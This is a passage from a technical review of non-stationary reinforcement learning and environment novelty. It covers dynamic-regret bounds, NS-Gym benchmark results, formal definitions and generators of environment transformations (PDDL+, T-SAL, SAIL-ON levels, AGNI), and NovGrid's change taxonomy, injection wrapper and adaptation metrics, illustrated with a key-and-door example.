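B_p = Σₜ max_{s,a} ‖P_{t+1}(· | s, a) − P_t(· | s, a)‖₁

Many small changes and a few large ones can use up the same budget. Researchers then judge an agent by its dynamic regret, the reward it loses compared with the best performance in each process while that process is in force. Cheung and colleagues write it as

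Σₜ (ρ*_t − E[R_t(s_t, a_t)])

where ρ*_t is the highest long-run average reward that M_t would allow if it lasted forever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is no discounting.

Static regret, the older measure, compares the agent with the best single policy over the whole period. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) shows that dynamic regret is always at least as large. Suppose the lock changes halfway through 1,000 runs, each success earns 1, and the only policies are to fetch the yellow key or the blue key. An agent that always fetches yellow earns 500. Neither fixed policy earns more, so its static regret is 0, but its dynamic regret is 500. Dynamic regret also grows when an agent misses an improvement, because it compares the agent with what is now possible, not with what the agent earned before.

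Cheung and colleagues' algorithm estimates the process from only the most recent W steps. A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one mixes in outdated data. Mixing can do more than blur the estimates. In one of their examples, the rules alternate between two versions of a two-state world. Under each version the agent can always cross from one state to the other in a single step, but with an unlucky sequence of choices it almost always stays where it is. The combined data then describe a world in which crossing is nearly impossible, although no such world ever existed. The algorithm avoids this trap by also considering transition functions slightly more favourable than the data support. Its dynamic regret grows at most as

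D S^(2/3) A^(1/2) (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) T^(3/4)

up to constants and logarithms. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest diameter of any M_t, meaning the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect. Setting the window requires the budgets, but a second algorithm tunes the window as it goes and achieves the same bound without them.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, improve the dependence on T. They let f_t(π) be the expected reward of policy π in round t, where a round may be a complete run. L is one plus the number of changes, and Δ adds up the largest change in f_t(π) from each round to the next. Their method, MASTER, has dynamic regret of order

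min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T}

without knowing L or Δ, for tasks that consist of separate runs. For a task that never restarts, it must know either the largest diameter or L and Δ to achieve this bound. MASTER runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over periods of different lengths. The short copies look for large changes and the long copies for small ones, and MASTER starts learning again when a test detects a change.

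No algorithm can improve the dependence on Δ in general. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves that for any algorithm there is a process on which dynamic regret grows at least as fast as Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). The proof uses abrupt changes to the transitions at regular intervals, so sudden change is among the hard cases.

### What the bounds imply for one abrupt change

One new lock sets L = 2 and leaves B_r at 0. It makes B_p = 2 because all the probability after one action moves from one state to another. The table gives the part of each bound that depends on time and change for T = 10,000, without constants, logarithms or the size of the process. Cheung and colleagues report the result in the second row, which comes from earlier work on processes with at most ℓ changes.

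| Bound | Growth | Value for one change |
|---|---|---|
| Variation budget (Cheung and colleagues) | (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 1,189 |
| Limited number of changes (earlier work) | ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 464 |
| Number of changes (Wei and Luo) | √(LT) | 141 |
| No change | √T | 100 |

A single abrupt change raises regret by a factor of only √2 under the best of these bounds. Learning an unchanging process for n rounds incurs regret of about √n, so learning two processes for T/2 rounds each incurs about 2√(T/2) = √(2T), compared with √T for one process over all T rounds. The agent in this calculation learns M′ from scratch, without using anything M′ has in common with M, so Langley's objection to complete relearning applies to the bound too.

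The budget B_p similarly doesn't measure how much of the transition function changes, because it takes the maximum over states and actions. One switch can use at most 2 units, and changing the result of a single action uses both, the same as replacing the entire transition function.

The omitted constants are also very large. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that MASTER's tests cannot detect any change unless T is at least 1.24 billion. For the simplest problem, a repeated choice between two options, the minimum is 143 billion. Below these values, MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. With constants and logarithms included, its regret bound for T = 10,000 is at least 44 million, although regret can't exceed 10,000 when each reward is at most 1. The bound is informative only above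 about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. In the paper's simulations of single-state problems with occasional abrupt changes, methods built on standard statistical change detection consistently outperformed MASTER.

The square-root bound is therefore good evidence about how regret grows over extremely long periods, but it gives almost no information about how fast a robot would recover from a new lock.

### NS-Gym

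NS-Gym offers a common set of test problems for these theories. Keplinger and colleagues built it on Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated environments. They write the transition function as P(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ stands for adjustable parameters such as gravity or the slipperiness of ice, and let θ change by a rule

θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, t)

A "scheduler" determines when θ changes, and an "update function" determines how. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an experimenter might make the pole heavier at every step and vary gravity at random every third step. In other environments, the experimenter can change the length of a pendulum, the power of a car's engine, or the probability that a step on ice goes in the intended direction.

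NS-Gym also controls what the agent learns about a change. The agent may get no notification, a flag indicating that a parameter has changed, or both the flag and the size of the change. A planner can also receive a snapshot of the current process, but never of a future one. Without detailed notification, the planner keeps its model of the old process.

Keplinger and colleagues compared six algorithms. The next table shows the average reward per run for five of them after one unannounced change in the probability that the agent moves in the intended direction. Frozen Lake is a grid of slippery ice with holes, and Bridge is another slippery grid. MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search) plans by simulating many possible futures, AlphaZero guides this kind of search with neural networks, and ADA-MCTS is an adaptive version of MCTS. DDQN uses a neural network trained in advance to estimate returns.

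| Environment | Probability after the change | RATS | AlphaZero | MCTS | ADA-MCTS | DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Bridge | 0.8 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.46 | −0.72 |
| Bridge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.78 |
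| Bridge | 0.4 | −0.98 | −0.26 | −0.58 | −0.54 | −0.82 |

RATS did well on Frozen Lake despite having no information about the change, which Keplinger and colleagues attribute to its caution. But it scored almost nothing on Bridge at 0.8, where AlphaZero scored 0.92. Worst-case planning evidently does not always handle unannounced change well, even when only one probability changes. In CartPole, with the pole's mass changed to 1, MCTS scored 601 and DDQN 136, so searching with an outdated model worked much better than following an outdated network.

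In a second set of experiments, the parameters kept changing during the run. Keplinger and colleagues conclude that detailed notification generally helps. In CartPole, it raised the score of MCTS from 149 to 703, although AlphaZero's fell from 251 to 204. On Frozen Lake, notification improved the average in only one of the seven configurations they ran both with and without it, and many of the differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Even an agent with up-to-date parameters plans for the process as it is at that moment, and the process will have changed by the time the plan is complete.

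### Whether one unforeseen change is a special case

Formally, a sudden change from M to M′ fits most of these theories. It is a non-stationary MDP with one switch, a two-mode chain that never returns to its first mode, and a process with a small variation budget. The difficulty is that the change should be unforeseen, while these approaches specify in advance what kinds of change can occur. Hidden-mode methods allow the time of a change to be unknown, but the new process must belong to a family that the designer has specified. Bounded drift requires a known maximum rate of change. NS-Gym can simulate a broader range of changes, but each is still a new value for a parameter that somebody has already made adjustable.

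Wei and Luo come closest to handling a change whose timing and content are both unknown. The drawback of this generality is that they treat M′ as a new learning problem, whereas novelty researchers expect most of what the agent knows about M to still be true.

Balloch argues for studying only two MDPs related by a transformation, because limiting the kinds of change should make efficient methods easier to find. In Balloch's view, work on non-stationary reinforcement learning has tended to seek general solutions to changing environments, and so has remained theoretical or had limited applicability.

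This leaves out gradual change. Balloch's examples of why agents must adapt include warehouse robots that deteriorate, new slang entering a language and shifts in how online crowds behave, and most of these happen gradually. Balloch acknowledges the gap and leaves continuous change to future work.

Gradual change is harder in one respect, because the agent never has a settled process to learn. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that if the process keeps changing by at least some fixed amount per round, even the best possible regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The loss may still be tolerable if the drift is slow. If the process drifts by c per round, the total change Δ is about cT, and the bound Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) becomes c^(1/3)T. When c is one millionth, the loss is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants.

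The two kinds of change also overlap, because a gradual change in the process can cause a sudden change in the best policy. In the earlier example of the agent that needs a log, breaking the tree costs 5 and walking costs 6. If the cost of breaking the tree rises by a steady 0.01 a day, breaking it remains the best policy for a hundred days and then becomes the worse choice.

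## How can changes be specified and generated without reference to an agent's experience?

Some researchers specify a change from M to M′ by giving only the two environments, or a rule for turning one into the other. Such an environment transformation is the same for every agent, whether or not it surprises any of them. If the choice of M′ depended on what each agent had already encountered, agents with different histories could not take the same test.

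### Langley's four families of change

Langley describes an environment as a setting in space and time that contains structures. Processes change the structures, and constraints limit what can happen. A transformation can alter the setting, structures, processes, or constraints.

Spatio-temporal transformations alter the setting. They might enlarge the region, replace flat ground with the surface of a sphere, or make the viscosity of water vary from place to place. Structural transformations add or remove categories of object, or give objects new attributes. Process transformations add, remove or adjust mechanisms. For example, hailstorms might begin, jumping might become possible, or a sensor might develop a blind spot. Constraint transformations alter the conditions under which processes operate, such as the temperature limits of a chemical reaction. They can also alter agents' goals or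 social rules, such as the rules of a race.

Changes in the same family can affect different parts of an MDP, and changes in different families can affect the same part. A hailstorm (a process change) and a new temperature limit (a constraint change) both alter the transition function. A blind spot is also a process change, but it alters the observation function. The new lock in the key-and-door room is a constraint change because it changes which keys can open the door.

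The families also suggest predictions. Langley expects agents to recover more easily from new categories and attributes than from changed interactions and capabilities. Another hypothesis is that global changes, such as thicker water everywhere, hurt performance more than local ones, but agents recover from them faster because they meet more evidence of the change. Testing these claims requires an exact way to write the changes down. Langley does not propose such a formalism, but argues that a full theory of novelty would include one.

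### Novelty as a pair of environments

Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, in *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, proposed such a formalism in 2022. They define an environment as

σ = (S, A, O, Ag, Tu, P, ω)

S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations, and Ag is the set of agents. The turn function Tu specifies which agent acts in each state. P is the transition function, written γ in the paper, and ω gives the probability that an agent receives a given observation in a given state.

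They define a novelty as a triple (σ, σ_M, α) of an original environment, a modified environment and an agent that can operate in both. The two environments must have different transition functions or sometimes give α different observations. Only what the agent can sense and do matters, not its policy, knowledge or training. Repainting a door is therefore not a novelty for a robot that cannot detect colour. The new lock is a novelty even for an agent that trained with both colours of key, whereas under Balloch's definition it is not.

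Goel and colleagues use "novelty" differently. In NovelGym, flipping the grid's layout is a transformation, and it is a novelty only for agents whose knowledge or perception it disrupts. The flip would be a novelty for an agent that relies on a remembered layout, but might not be for one that navigates by laser range-finder. Dannenhauer and colleagues have a practical reason for their usage. If novelty depended on experience, testers could compare two agents on the same novelty only if both had identical histories.

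The triple also does not include the time of the change. It describes a difference between two environments, and the experimenter makes the change sudden by switching from one to the other without warning.

The tuple also has no reward function. Dannenhauer and colleagues assume that the measure of performance stays the same in both environments, so a change in reward alone is not a novelty by their definition. A clouded camera is a novelty because it changes ω.

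### Editing a planning domain

Dannenhauer and colleagues produce new environments by editing descriptions written in PDDL+, a version of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which is a standard input language for planners. A PDDL domain file lists the types of object, the facts that can hold, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. A separate problem file gives a starting state and a goal. PDDL+ adds events, which happen by themselves when their conditions hold, and processes, which cause continuous change.

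They define 24 operators that each make one kind of edit, such as removing an action, adding an event or changing a probability. The table shows three of them applied to "open the door" in the key-and-door room. Before any edit, the start state had a value of 0.590.

| Operator | Edit | Value of the old policy | Best value now available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a precondition | The door no longer needs a key | 0.590 | 0.729 |
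| Add a precondition | The door needs both keys | 0 | 0.478 |
| Change an effect's probability | The door jams on one attempt in ten | 0.584 | 0.584 |

Replacing the yellow key with the blue one takes two edits, one to remove a precondition and one to add another. If the file stored the required colour as a value, one edit could change it. The number of edits between two environments therefore depends on how the description is written. Some edits have no effect on their own. For example, a new object type does nothing until an action, event or process refers to it.

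Even a single edit can produce a very large number of variants. Dannenhauer and colleagues estimated lower bounds for three domains from the 2018 International Planning Competition, assuming among other things that a numerical quantity can take 100 values. The bounds were 1,570,323 variants for Data Network, in which servers process and exchange data, 48,573 for Snake and 42,794 for Termes. If every Data Network variant allowed about as many further edits, there would be roughly 2.5 trillion sequences of two edits. These figures count descriptions, and different descriptions can produce identical behavior. The set of variants is arguably still a closed world, because it can be enumerated in advance, but it is far larger than any list of changes a person would write by hand.

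### Relevance, noticeability and controllability

Many random edits would make poor tests because the agent's sensors might not detect the change, or the change might affect only a region the agent never visits. Dannenhauer and colleagues therefore look for learnable transformations, meaning ones that pass three filters. Let J_σ(π, s) be the agent's expected performance when it starts in state s of environment σ and follows policy π, which may depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations.

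A transformation is relevant if it changes the expected performance of some policy from some starting state:

J_σ(π, s₀) ≠ J_σM(π, s₀) for some π and s₀

It is noticeable if some policy leads to different observations. More exactly, there must be a policy π and a set H of histories of some length n that almost always occur in the modified environment and almost never in the original:

Pr(H | π, σ_M) > 1 − ε and Pr(H | π, σ) < ε

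In the earlier example, the door had always jammed on one attempt in ten. Three failures in a row with the yellow key therefore have probability 0.001 before the lock changes and 1 afterwards, so the change is noticeable at ε = 0.01.

A transformation is controllable if some policy does better in the modified environment than the policy that was optimal in the original. With π* as the old optimum, there must be a policy π′ such that

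J_σM(π′, s) ≥ J_σM(π*, s) for every state s, with > for at least one

The paper's printed formula compares a policy with itself at one point and omits the strict inequality, so every transformation would satisfy it. The condition above instead follows the paper's verbal definition.

The new lock passes all three filters. A door that no longer needs a key also passes them, because a policy that goes straight to the door now does better. A bricked-up doorway is relevant and noticeable but not controllable, since every policy now earns 0.

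The door that starts to jam on one attempt in ten is relevant, because the value of the old policy falls from 0.590 to 0.584. It is not controllable, because trying again remains the best response. It is also hard to notice. If the agent could shut the door and reopen it, it would need 44 attempts to have more than a 0.99 chance of seeing at least one jam.

Relevance is a weak condition that even a cosmetic change can meet. Suppose someone paints a red door green and nothing else changes. A policy of heading for the goal only if the door is red would earn 0.590 before the change and 0 afterwards, so the new paint is formally relevant to any agent that can see colour. A stricter filter would consider only policies that a competent agent might follow.

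Dannenhauer and colleagues also mention an unobservable event that immediately destroys the agent. Suppose it happens during the first step, whatever the agent does. The event is relevant because the value of the start state falls from 0.590 to 0. It is not noticeable because the agent receives no further observations. It is not controllable because no policy avoids it. If the event happened on only one square and the agent could walk around that square, the event would be controllable but still not noticeable.

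The filters therefore exclude this event in either form. The paper's introduction describes unlearnable transformations as having no effect on agents by definition, but destruction is an effect. The formal conditions are the better guide because they exclude the event on the grounds that the agent cannot learn from it. An agent that could restart and remember how its earlier runs ended might notice the change, but the definition covers only a single history.

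### What the generator produced

Dannenhauer and colleagues tested their generator on Data Network by searching for one-step changes to the transition model. They considered only added effects that could apply to things the action or event already involved, which left 136 changes out of at least 1.57 million possible variants.

For each change, the researchers prepared ten problems, adding starting facts so that the altered action or event could occur. A planner made one plan from the modified description and another from the original, and a simulator ran both plans in the modified domain. If the two plans' costs differed on any of the ten problems, the researchers counted the change as relevant. They then repeated the comparison on the competition's problems, where the average plan cost in the unmodified domain was 647.

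All 136 changes made some difference. A few made the problems trivial, a good number made them easier, many had a small effect, and a few made them slightly harder. By contrast, designers who write tests by hand usually look for changes that cause trouble.

The experiment measured something closer to controllability than to relevance. Relevance compares one policy in two environments, whereas this test compared two plans in the same modified environment. Controllability requires the plan made with knowledge of the change to have a lower cost than the old plan, but the test also counted cases where its cost was higher. Dannenhauer and colleagues report results only for relevance and leave tests of the other two filters to future work, although they argue that every change in a fully observable domain like this one is noticeable. The agent replanned but did not learn, so the experiment does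 not show that the changes are learnable.

*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) added a person to the procedure. A developer describes a game in the generator's language, generates about a hundred variants, picks a promising one, programs it into the real game and measures its effect on an existing agent. Each change took two to four hours, excluding the time to write the initial description.

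Bercasio and colleagues' Monopoly agent won an average of 6,943 out of 10,000 games against three opponents. When players had to pay rent only if the property's owner was in jail, its wins fell by 99.9%. In VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*, the agent's win rate fell from 99.1% to 39.8% when the game rotated the player 90 degrees every three turns. They chose changes that looked likely to matter and could revise or discard weak ones, so these results do not show how disruptive a typical generated change is. They also did not test whether another policy could have done better under the new rules.

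Errors in the description can also affect the results. The Monopoly file included an extra turn after certain dice rolls, although the simulator did not allow one. The generator then produced changes to extra turns that were too far from the actual game.

### T-SAL

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) extended this approach with the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL). A T-SAL environment has a domain, which describes the dynamics, and a scenario generator, which draws a starting state at random and defines how to calculate performance. Unlike PDDL+, T-SAL lets actions and events create new objects during a run.

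R-transformations change the domain, and T-transformations change the scenario generator. Molineaux and colleagues define 30 R-transformations, which add, remove or adjust elements such as object types, preconditions, events and processes. In the key-and-door room, adding a precondition for opening the door would be an R-transformation. Scattering the keys at random, adding a third key or rewarding the agent for staying in the room would be T-transformations. In MDP terms, R-transformations mainly affect the transition function and the sets of states and actions, while T-transformations affect the starting-state distribution and the reward.

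T-SAL therefore includes the reward changes that the 2022 definition left out. But Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that T-SAL cannot describe what an agent observes. It cannot express a clouded camera or a lost GPS signal, though both fit the 2022 definition.

### The SAIL-ON levels as formal tests

SAIL-ON began with nine kinds of novelty, including object attributes, capabilities and context, and Langley matched each to part of the four-family framework. A working group in the programme later settled on eight levels. Participants also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard to detect and accommodate (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*).

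The definitions were informal. According to the programme's notes, people would disagree about which behaviour is "goal-oriented", for example, and the groups that created novelties applied different standards. Molineaux and colleagues turned each level into a test that takes a sequence of transformations and returns yes or no.

| Level | Informal meaning | What the formal test looks for |
|---|---|---|
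| 1. Objects | Things without goals | A new type or property of object, or new starting values for a property |
| 2. Agents | Other entities with goals | The same, for types of agent |
| 3. Actions | Behaviour of other agents | New conditions or effects for an action that the agent under test cannot perform |
| 4. Relations | Static links between entities | A change involving a fixed fact that links two or more entities |
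| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | A changed action effect on a fact that links two or more entities |
| 6. Environments | Conditions that may affect the whole task | Changed quantities, events or processes outside agents' control |
| 7. Goals | Aims of other agents | A new performance calculation |
| 8. Events | State changes that no agent chooses | A changed event that depends on both outside conditions and agents' actions |

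Doctor and colleagues call level 6 "Rules" and define it as global constraints on all entities. The formal test for level 7 is broader than the level's informal meaning, because a new performance calculation can apply to the agent under test as well as to others.

The test for relations illustrates how these work. It asks whether there is a function f, meaning a property or relationship that has a value in every state, for which four things are true:

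1. The transformations create f, change how it gets its starting values, or add it to or remove it from a condition for an action or process.
2. f links at least two entities.
3. No action, event or process in the modified domain changes f.
4. f affects the dynamics or the performance measure.

Molineaux and colleagues give an example from a version of CartPole with blocks on the track. A new function assigns a minimum distance to each pair of cart and block, and a new precondition forbids any push that would bring them closer than that. The change passes because the function links two entities, stays constant, and restricts what the agent can do.

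Suppose that in the new lock example, "open the door" originally required holding(agent, yellow key), and two edits replace the yellow key with the blue one. The function "holding" appears in the edited preconditions and links an agent to a key, but it fails condition 3 because picking up a key changes what the agent holds. (The symbolic version of this condition joins its clauses with "or", so it would accept "holding", which no event changes, but the verbal definition requires all the clauses to be true.) The lock also fails the other seven tests. Level 3 excludes it because the agent under test opens the door itself, and the remaining tests are for other kinds of edit.

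Suppose instead that the domain contained a function fits(key, door), and that opening the door required holding any key that fits. The new lock is then a change in the starting values of "fits", made by replacing the function's generator. The change passes the test for relations because "fits" links two entities, never changes during a run and matters for opening the door. It also passes the test for objects, which accepts new starting values for any relevant property of an object. SAIL-ON intended its levels to be mutually exclusive, but the new lock belongs to two levels under this description and none under the earlier one.

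Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that a change's category can depend on how someone has modelled the domain, and that an agent with its own learned description might classify the change differently from a human observer. Two people who apply the formal tests to the same file will reach the same answer, but the tests do not determine which file to use.

### Generating changes from successful runs

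In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) generate changes for terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. These tasks have no compact domain file to edit. Their system, AGNI, starts from runs in which a model solved the task. It uses language models to identify an assumption behind the solution, for example that a certain folder is writable, and then builds an environment where that assumption is false. The instructions and the grading program stay the same.

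AGNI keeps a new environment only if the original reference solution fails there, an adapted solution works, and the solver model succeeds at least once. It also checks the successful runs to confirm that the solver encountered the change and adapted to it. These checks are practical counterparts of relevance, controllability and noticeability. They are stricter in one respect, because they reject any change that leaves the old solution working, such as a door that no longer needs a key.

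The method refers to an agent's behaviour, since one model's runs determine which assumptions to break. But it produces a pair of environments on which anyone can test any agent. When Singh and colleagues ran seven models on three sets of these tasks, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs involved the changed component, and at most 2.7% were successful runs that bypassed it. The changes therefore affected models other than the one whose runs suggested them.

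## How does NovGrid classify, inject and score changes?

NovGrid supplies only eleven changes, which its designers wrote by hand to illustrate a classification, whereas Dannenhauer and colleagues' generator can list thousands of variants of a single domain. Balloch and colleagues built NovGrid on MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds with doors, keys, balls and lava, and defined four scores for an agent's response to a change. Balloch's later dissertation restates the scheme but reverses the meaning of a high value on one of the scores.

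### What stays fixed

NovGrid keeps the number of actions, the shape of the observations and the agent's mission the same in M and M′. An action that did nothing in M can have an effect in M′. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the documentation page for MiniGrid's standard key task, lists seven actions, of which "drop" and "done" are unused. A change could therefore give "drop" a purpose without adding an output to the agent's network. The agent sees a window of 7 × 7 tiles and receives three numbers for each tile, which encode the object's type, colour and state. An agent that has only met locked doors can therefore observe an unlocked one in the same format.

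The mission is to reach the goal. Balloch and colleagues (2022) interpreted a fixed mission as ruling out any change in the rewards from the environment. The dissertation rules out only changes to the reward for reaching the goal. This narrower assumption better fits the dissertation's lava example, in which lava gives a reward of −1 and ends the run in M but is safe to walk on in M′, so both the reward function and the transition function change. The list of supplied changes instead describes lava as ending the run with no reward, so only the transition function changes.

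### Three ways to sort a change

NovGrid first divides changes into object changes and action changes. An object change affects things the agent does not control, such as keys and doors, and may add or remove them. An action change affects the conditions under which an action works, or its results.

The second distinction is between unary and relational changes (Balloch and colleagues call the latter "non-unary"). A unary change affects a property of one thing, such as whether a door is locked, while a relational change affects a link between two or more things, such as which key fits which door.

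The third compares the best solutions in M and M′. The best solution is longer after a barrier novelty, shorter after a shortcut novelty, and the same length after a delta novelty.

These distinctions give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The eleven supplied changes cover all of them because DoorLockToggle works in both directions.

| Change | What is different in M′ | Object or action | Unary or relational | Type |
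|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorLockToggle | An unlocked door is now locked | Object | Unary | Barrier |
| DoorLockToggle (reverse) | A locked door is now unlocked | Object | Unary | Shortcut |
| GoalLocationChange | The goal is in another place | Object | Unary | Delta |
| DoorNumKeys | The door needs two keys instead of one | Object | Relational | Barrier |
| DoorKeyChange | A different key opens the door | Object | Relational | Delta |
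| ImperviousToLava | Lava no longer harms the agent | Object | Relational | Shortcut |
| ActionRepetition | Picking something up takes two commands instead of one | Action | Unary | Barrier |
| ColorRestriction | The agent can handle only blue objects instead of only yellow ones | Action | Unary | Delta |
| ActionRadius | The agent can pick things up from two cells away instead of one | Action | Unary | Shortcut |
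| TransitionDeterminism | Actions no longer always have their intended result | Action | Relational | Barrier |
| Burdening | The agent's speed depends on whether it is carrying something | Action | Relational | Delta |
| ForwardMoveSpeed | Each forward command moves the agent two cells instead of one | Action | Relational | Shortcut |

The first two distinctions, like the SAIL-ON levels, depend on how someone describes the world. Balloch and colleagues treat DoorKeyChange, the new lock from the key-and-door room, as a change in the relation between a key and a door. But it also changes a precondition of "open the door", which would make it an action change by their definitions. They place ActionRadius among the unary changes, yet describe it as a change to the "relational preconditions" of an action because it concerns the distance between the agent and an object.

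### Does the length of the best solution identify the type?

The terms "barrier" and "shortcut" describe the direction of a change. The table lists ActionRepetition as a barrier because picking something up goes from one command to two. In the text, Balloch and colleagues describe the reverse, which is a shortcut because an agent that needed two commands now needs one. Swapping M and M′ always turns a barrier into a shortcut, but a delta is still classified as a delta.

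Balloch and colleagues define a delta novelty as one after which the best solutions "are the same". Read literally, this excludes their own example of a door that requires a different key, because the best solution now uses the blue key instead of the yellow one, and only its length is the same. It would also make delta novelties trivial, since an agent that already had an optimal policy would have nothing to relearn. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) more accurately describe the new lock as requiring different sequences of states and actions "of similar length and complexity".

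The type can depend on the layout of the room even when nothing is random. Balloch and colleagues suggest that under Burdening an agent might move at twice the usual speed with empty hands and at half speed when carrying something. If the agent walks *a* cells to the key and then *b* cells carrying it, the walking takes *a* + *b* steps in M and *a*/2 + 2*b* steps in M′.

| Cells without the key | Cells with the key | Steps in M | Steps in M′ | Type |
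|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Delta |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | Shortcut |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 | Barrier |

With these speeds, Burdening is a delta novelty only if the agent walks exactly twice as far without the key as with it. GoalLocationChange is a delta novelty only if the new goal is the same distance away as the old one.

Length is an even less reliable guide when transitions are random. TransitionDeterminism is clearly a barrier if a failed action only wastes a step. For example, if each action works with probability 0.8, a six-step solution takes 7.5 steps on average. But suppose a room has two routes to the goal, a six-step route past some lava and an eight-step route that avoids it. In M every action works, so the short route is best, with a value of 0.590 at a discount factor of 0.9. In M′ the agent has a 0.05 chance of sliding into the lava on each of the third and fourth steps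 of the short route. Sliding into the lava ends the run with no reward.

The short route now succeeds with probability 0.95², or about 0.90, and its value of 0.533 still beats the long route's 0.478. Successful runs still take six steps, so the change is a delta if only those runs are counted. Counting all runs makes it a shortcut, because runs that end in lava are short and lower the average to about 5.8 steps. Yet the best achievable value has dropped. If the chance of sliding rises to 0.2, the short route's value falls to 0.378 and the eight-step route becomes the best, which makes the change a barrier. Comparing the best achievable values in M and M′ would avoid this confusion.

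*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), an experimental study that uses NovGrid, compares solutions by cost and complexity as well as length. It describes a shortcut as a change that makes the solution substantially shorter, less costly and less complex, and a barrier as one that does the reverse. The three criteria agree on the changes in the study but could conflict on others. For example, if a new door beside the agent needed two keys, the solution might be shorter but more complex.

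### How the wrapper injects a change

NovGrid makes its changes through a wrapper, a layer of code around an environment that can change its behavior. The wrapper works with any MiniGrid world, including those built by other developers. At the start of each run, MiniGrid calls `reset`, which calls `_gen_grid` to lay out the walls, doors, keys and goal. The wrapper counts the runs, and when the count reaches `novelty_injection_episode`, a value set by the experimenter, it switches to two other functions, `_post_novelty_reset` and `_post_novelty_gen_grid`. Later runs take place in M′, without the agent being told.

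To add a new kind of change, a developer writes a new version of the second function. For the new lock, that function would place a door that the other key unlocks. NovGrid includes custom versions of several MiniGrid objects for this purpose. A change such as ForwardMoveSpeed also requires different code for carrying out an action, because rebuilding the room would not by itself make the agent walk faster.

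Because the switch happens at a reset, each run takes place entirely in M or entirely in M′, so NovGrid never tests how an agent handles a change in the middle of a run. For example, if the lock changed while the agent was standing at the door with the yellow key, the agent would have to abandon a nearly completed plan and go back for the blue key from a position where no run begins.

Resets also make recovery easier. An agent that keeps trying the wrong key eventually runs out of time and starts over with both keys back in place, whereas Langley's underwater vehicle would stay tangled in kelp because nothing resets it.

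Balloch and colleagues' later version of the code times the change in steps instead of runs and can take the agent through several worlds in sequence. A step count could fall in the middle of a run, but in the project's sample output the current run ends at the same step as each switch, so the old and new processes still never share a run.

The choice between runs and steps affects comparisons between agents. If one agent averages 20 steps per run and another 200, the second will have ten times as much experience by the thousandth run. The timing of the switch also matters, because an experimenter who injects a change too early may mistake unfinished learning for adaptability. *Is Exploration All You Need?* reports that many of the agents that did best after a change had learned the original task poorly or not at all. It attributes this to neural networks being easier to retrain before they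 have settled on a solution.

### The four metrics

NovGrid scores an agent in four ways. In the 2022 version, these are:

- **Resilience** is how much better the old policy does in M′ than a random agent, before any further learning.
- **Asymptotic adaptive performance** is the agent's final performance in M′, once learning has levelled off, minus that of a random agent.
- **Adaptive efficiency** is the number of interactions with M′ that the agent needs before its performance levels off, so a lower number is better.
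- **One-shot adaptive performance** is the agent's performance after a single run in M′.

Balloch's dissertation keeps the four names but changes the definition of resilience. It becomes the difference between the agent's best performance before the change and its performance afterwards without adaptation. Let J(π) be the old policy's performance in M, with J at its maximum before the change, and let J′(π) be its performance in M′. The two definitions are then

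2022: resilience = J′(π) − J′(random)

Dissertation: resilience = J(π) − J′(π)

A high score was good under the 2022 formula, but under the dissertation's formula it means the agent lost a lot of performance. The next table applies both formulas to the key-and-door room, with made-up scores for the random agent.

| Change | Old policy in M | Old policy in M′ | Random agent in M′ | Resilience (2022) | Resilience (dissertation) |
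|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lock takes the blue key | 0.590 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.590 |
| The door needs no key | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.10 | 0.490 | 0 |

The old policy fails completely after the first change and loses nothing after the second. The 2022 formula scores the second case higher, while the dissertation's formula scores it lower. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

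The definitions also differ in substance, because the 2022 score depends on how easy M′ is for a random agent. Balloch and colleagues note that a shortcut may let a random agent earn more without changing the trained agent's performance, in which case resilience falls. The dissertation's score avoids this problem but counts losses that no agent could prevent. For example, a door that starts to jam on one attempt in ten lowers the best available value by 0.006, so even an agent already acting optimally in M′ would get that score.

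Adaptive efficiency requires a rule for when performance has levelled off. In their 2023 experiments, Balloch and colleagues use the point at which a moving average reaches 95% of the agent's final performance. Under this rule, an agent can look efficient by converging quickly to a bad policy. For example, an agent that levels off at 0.3 after 1,000 steps gets a better efficiency score than one that levels off at 0.97 after 100,000, so the score means little without the final performance.

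The 95% rule has a further weakness with shortcuts, which comes from MiniGrid's reward. According to the Farama Foundation, a successful run earns

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

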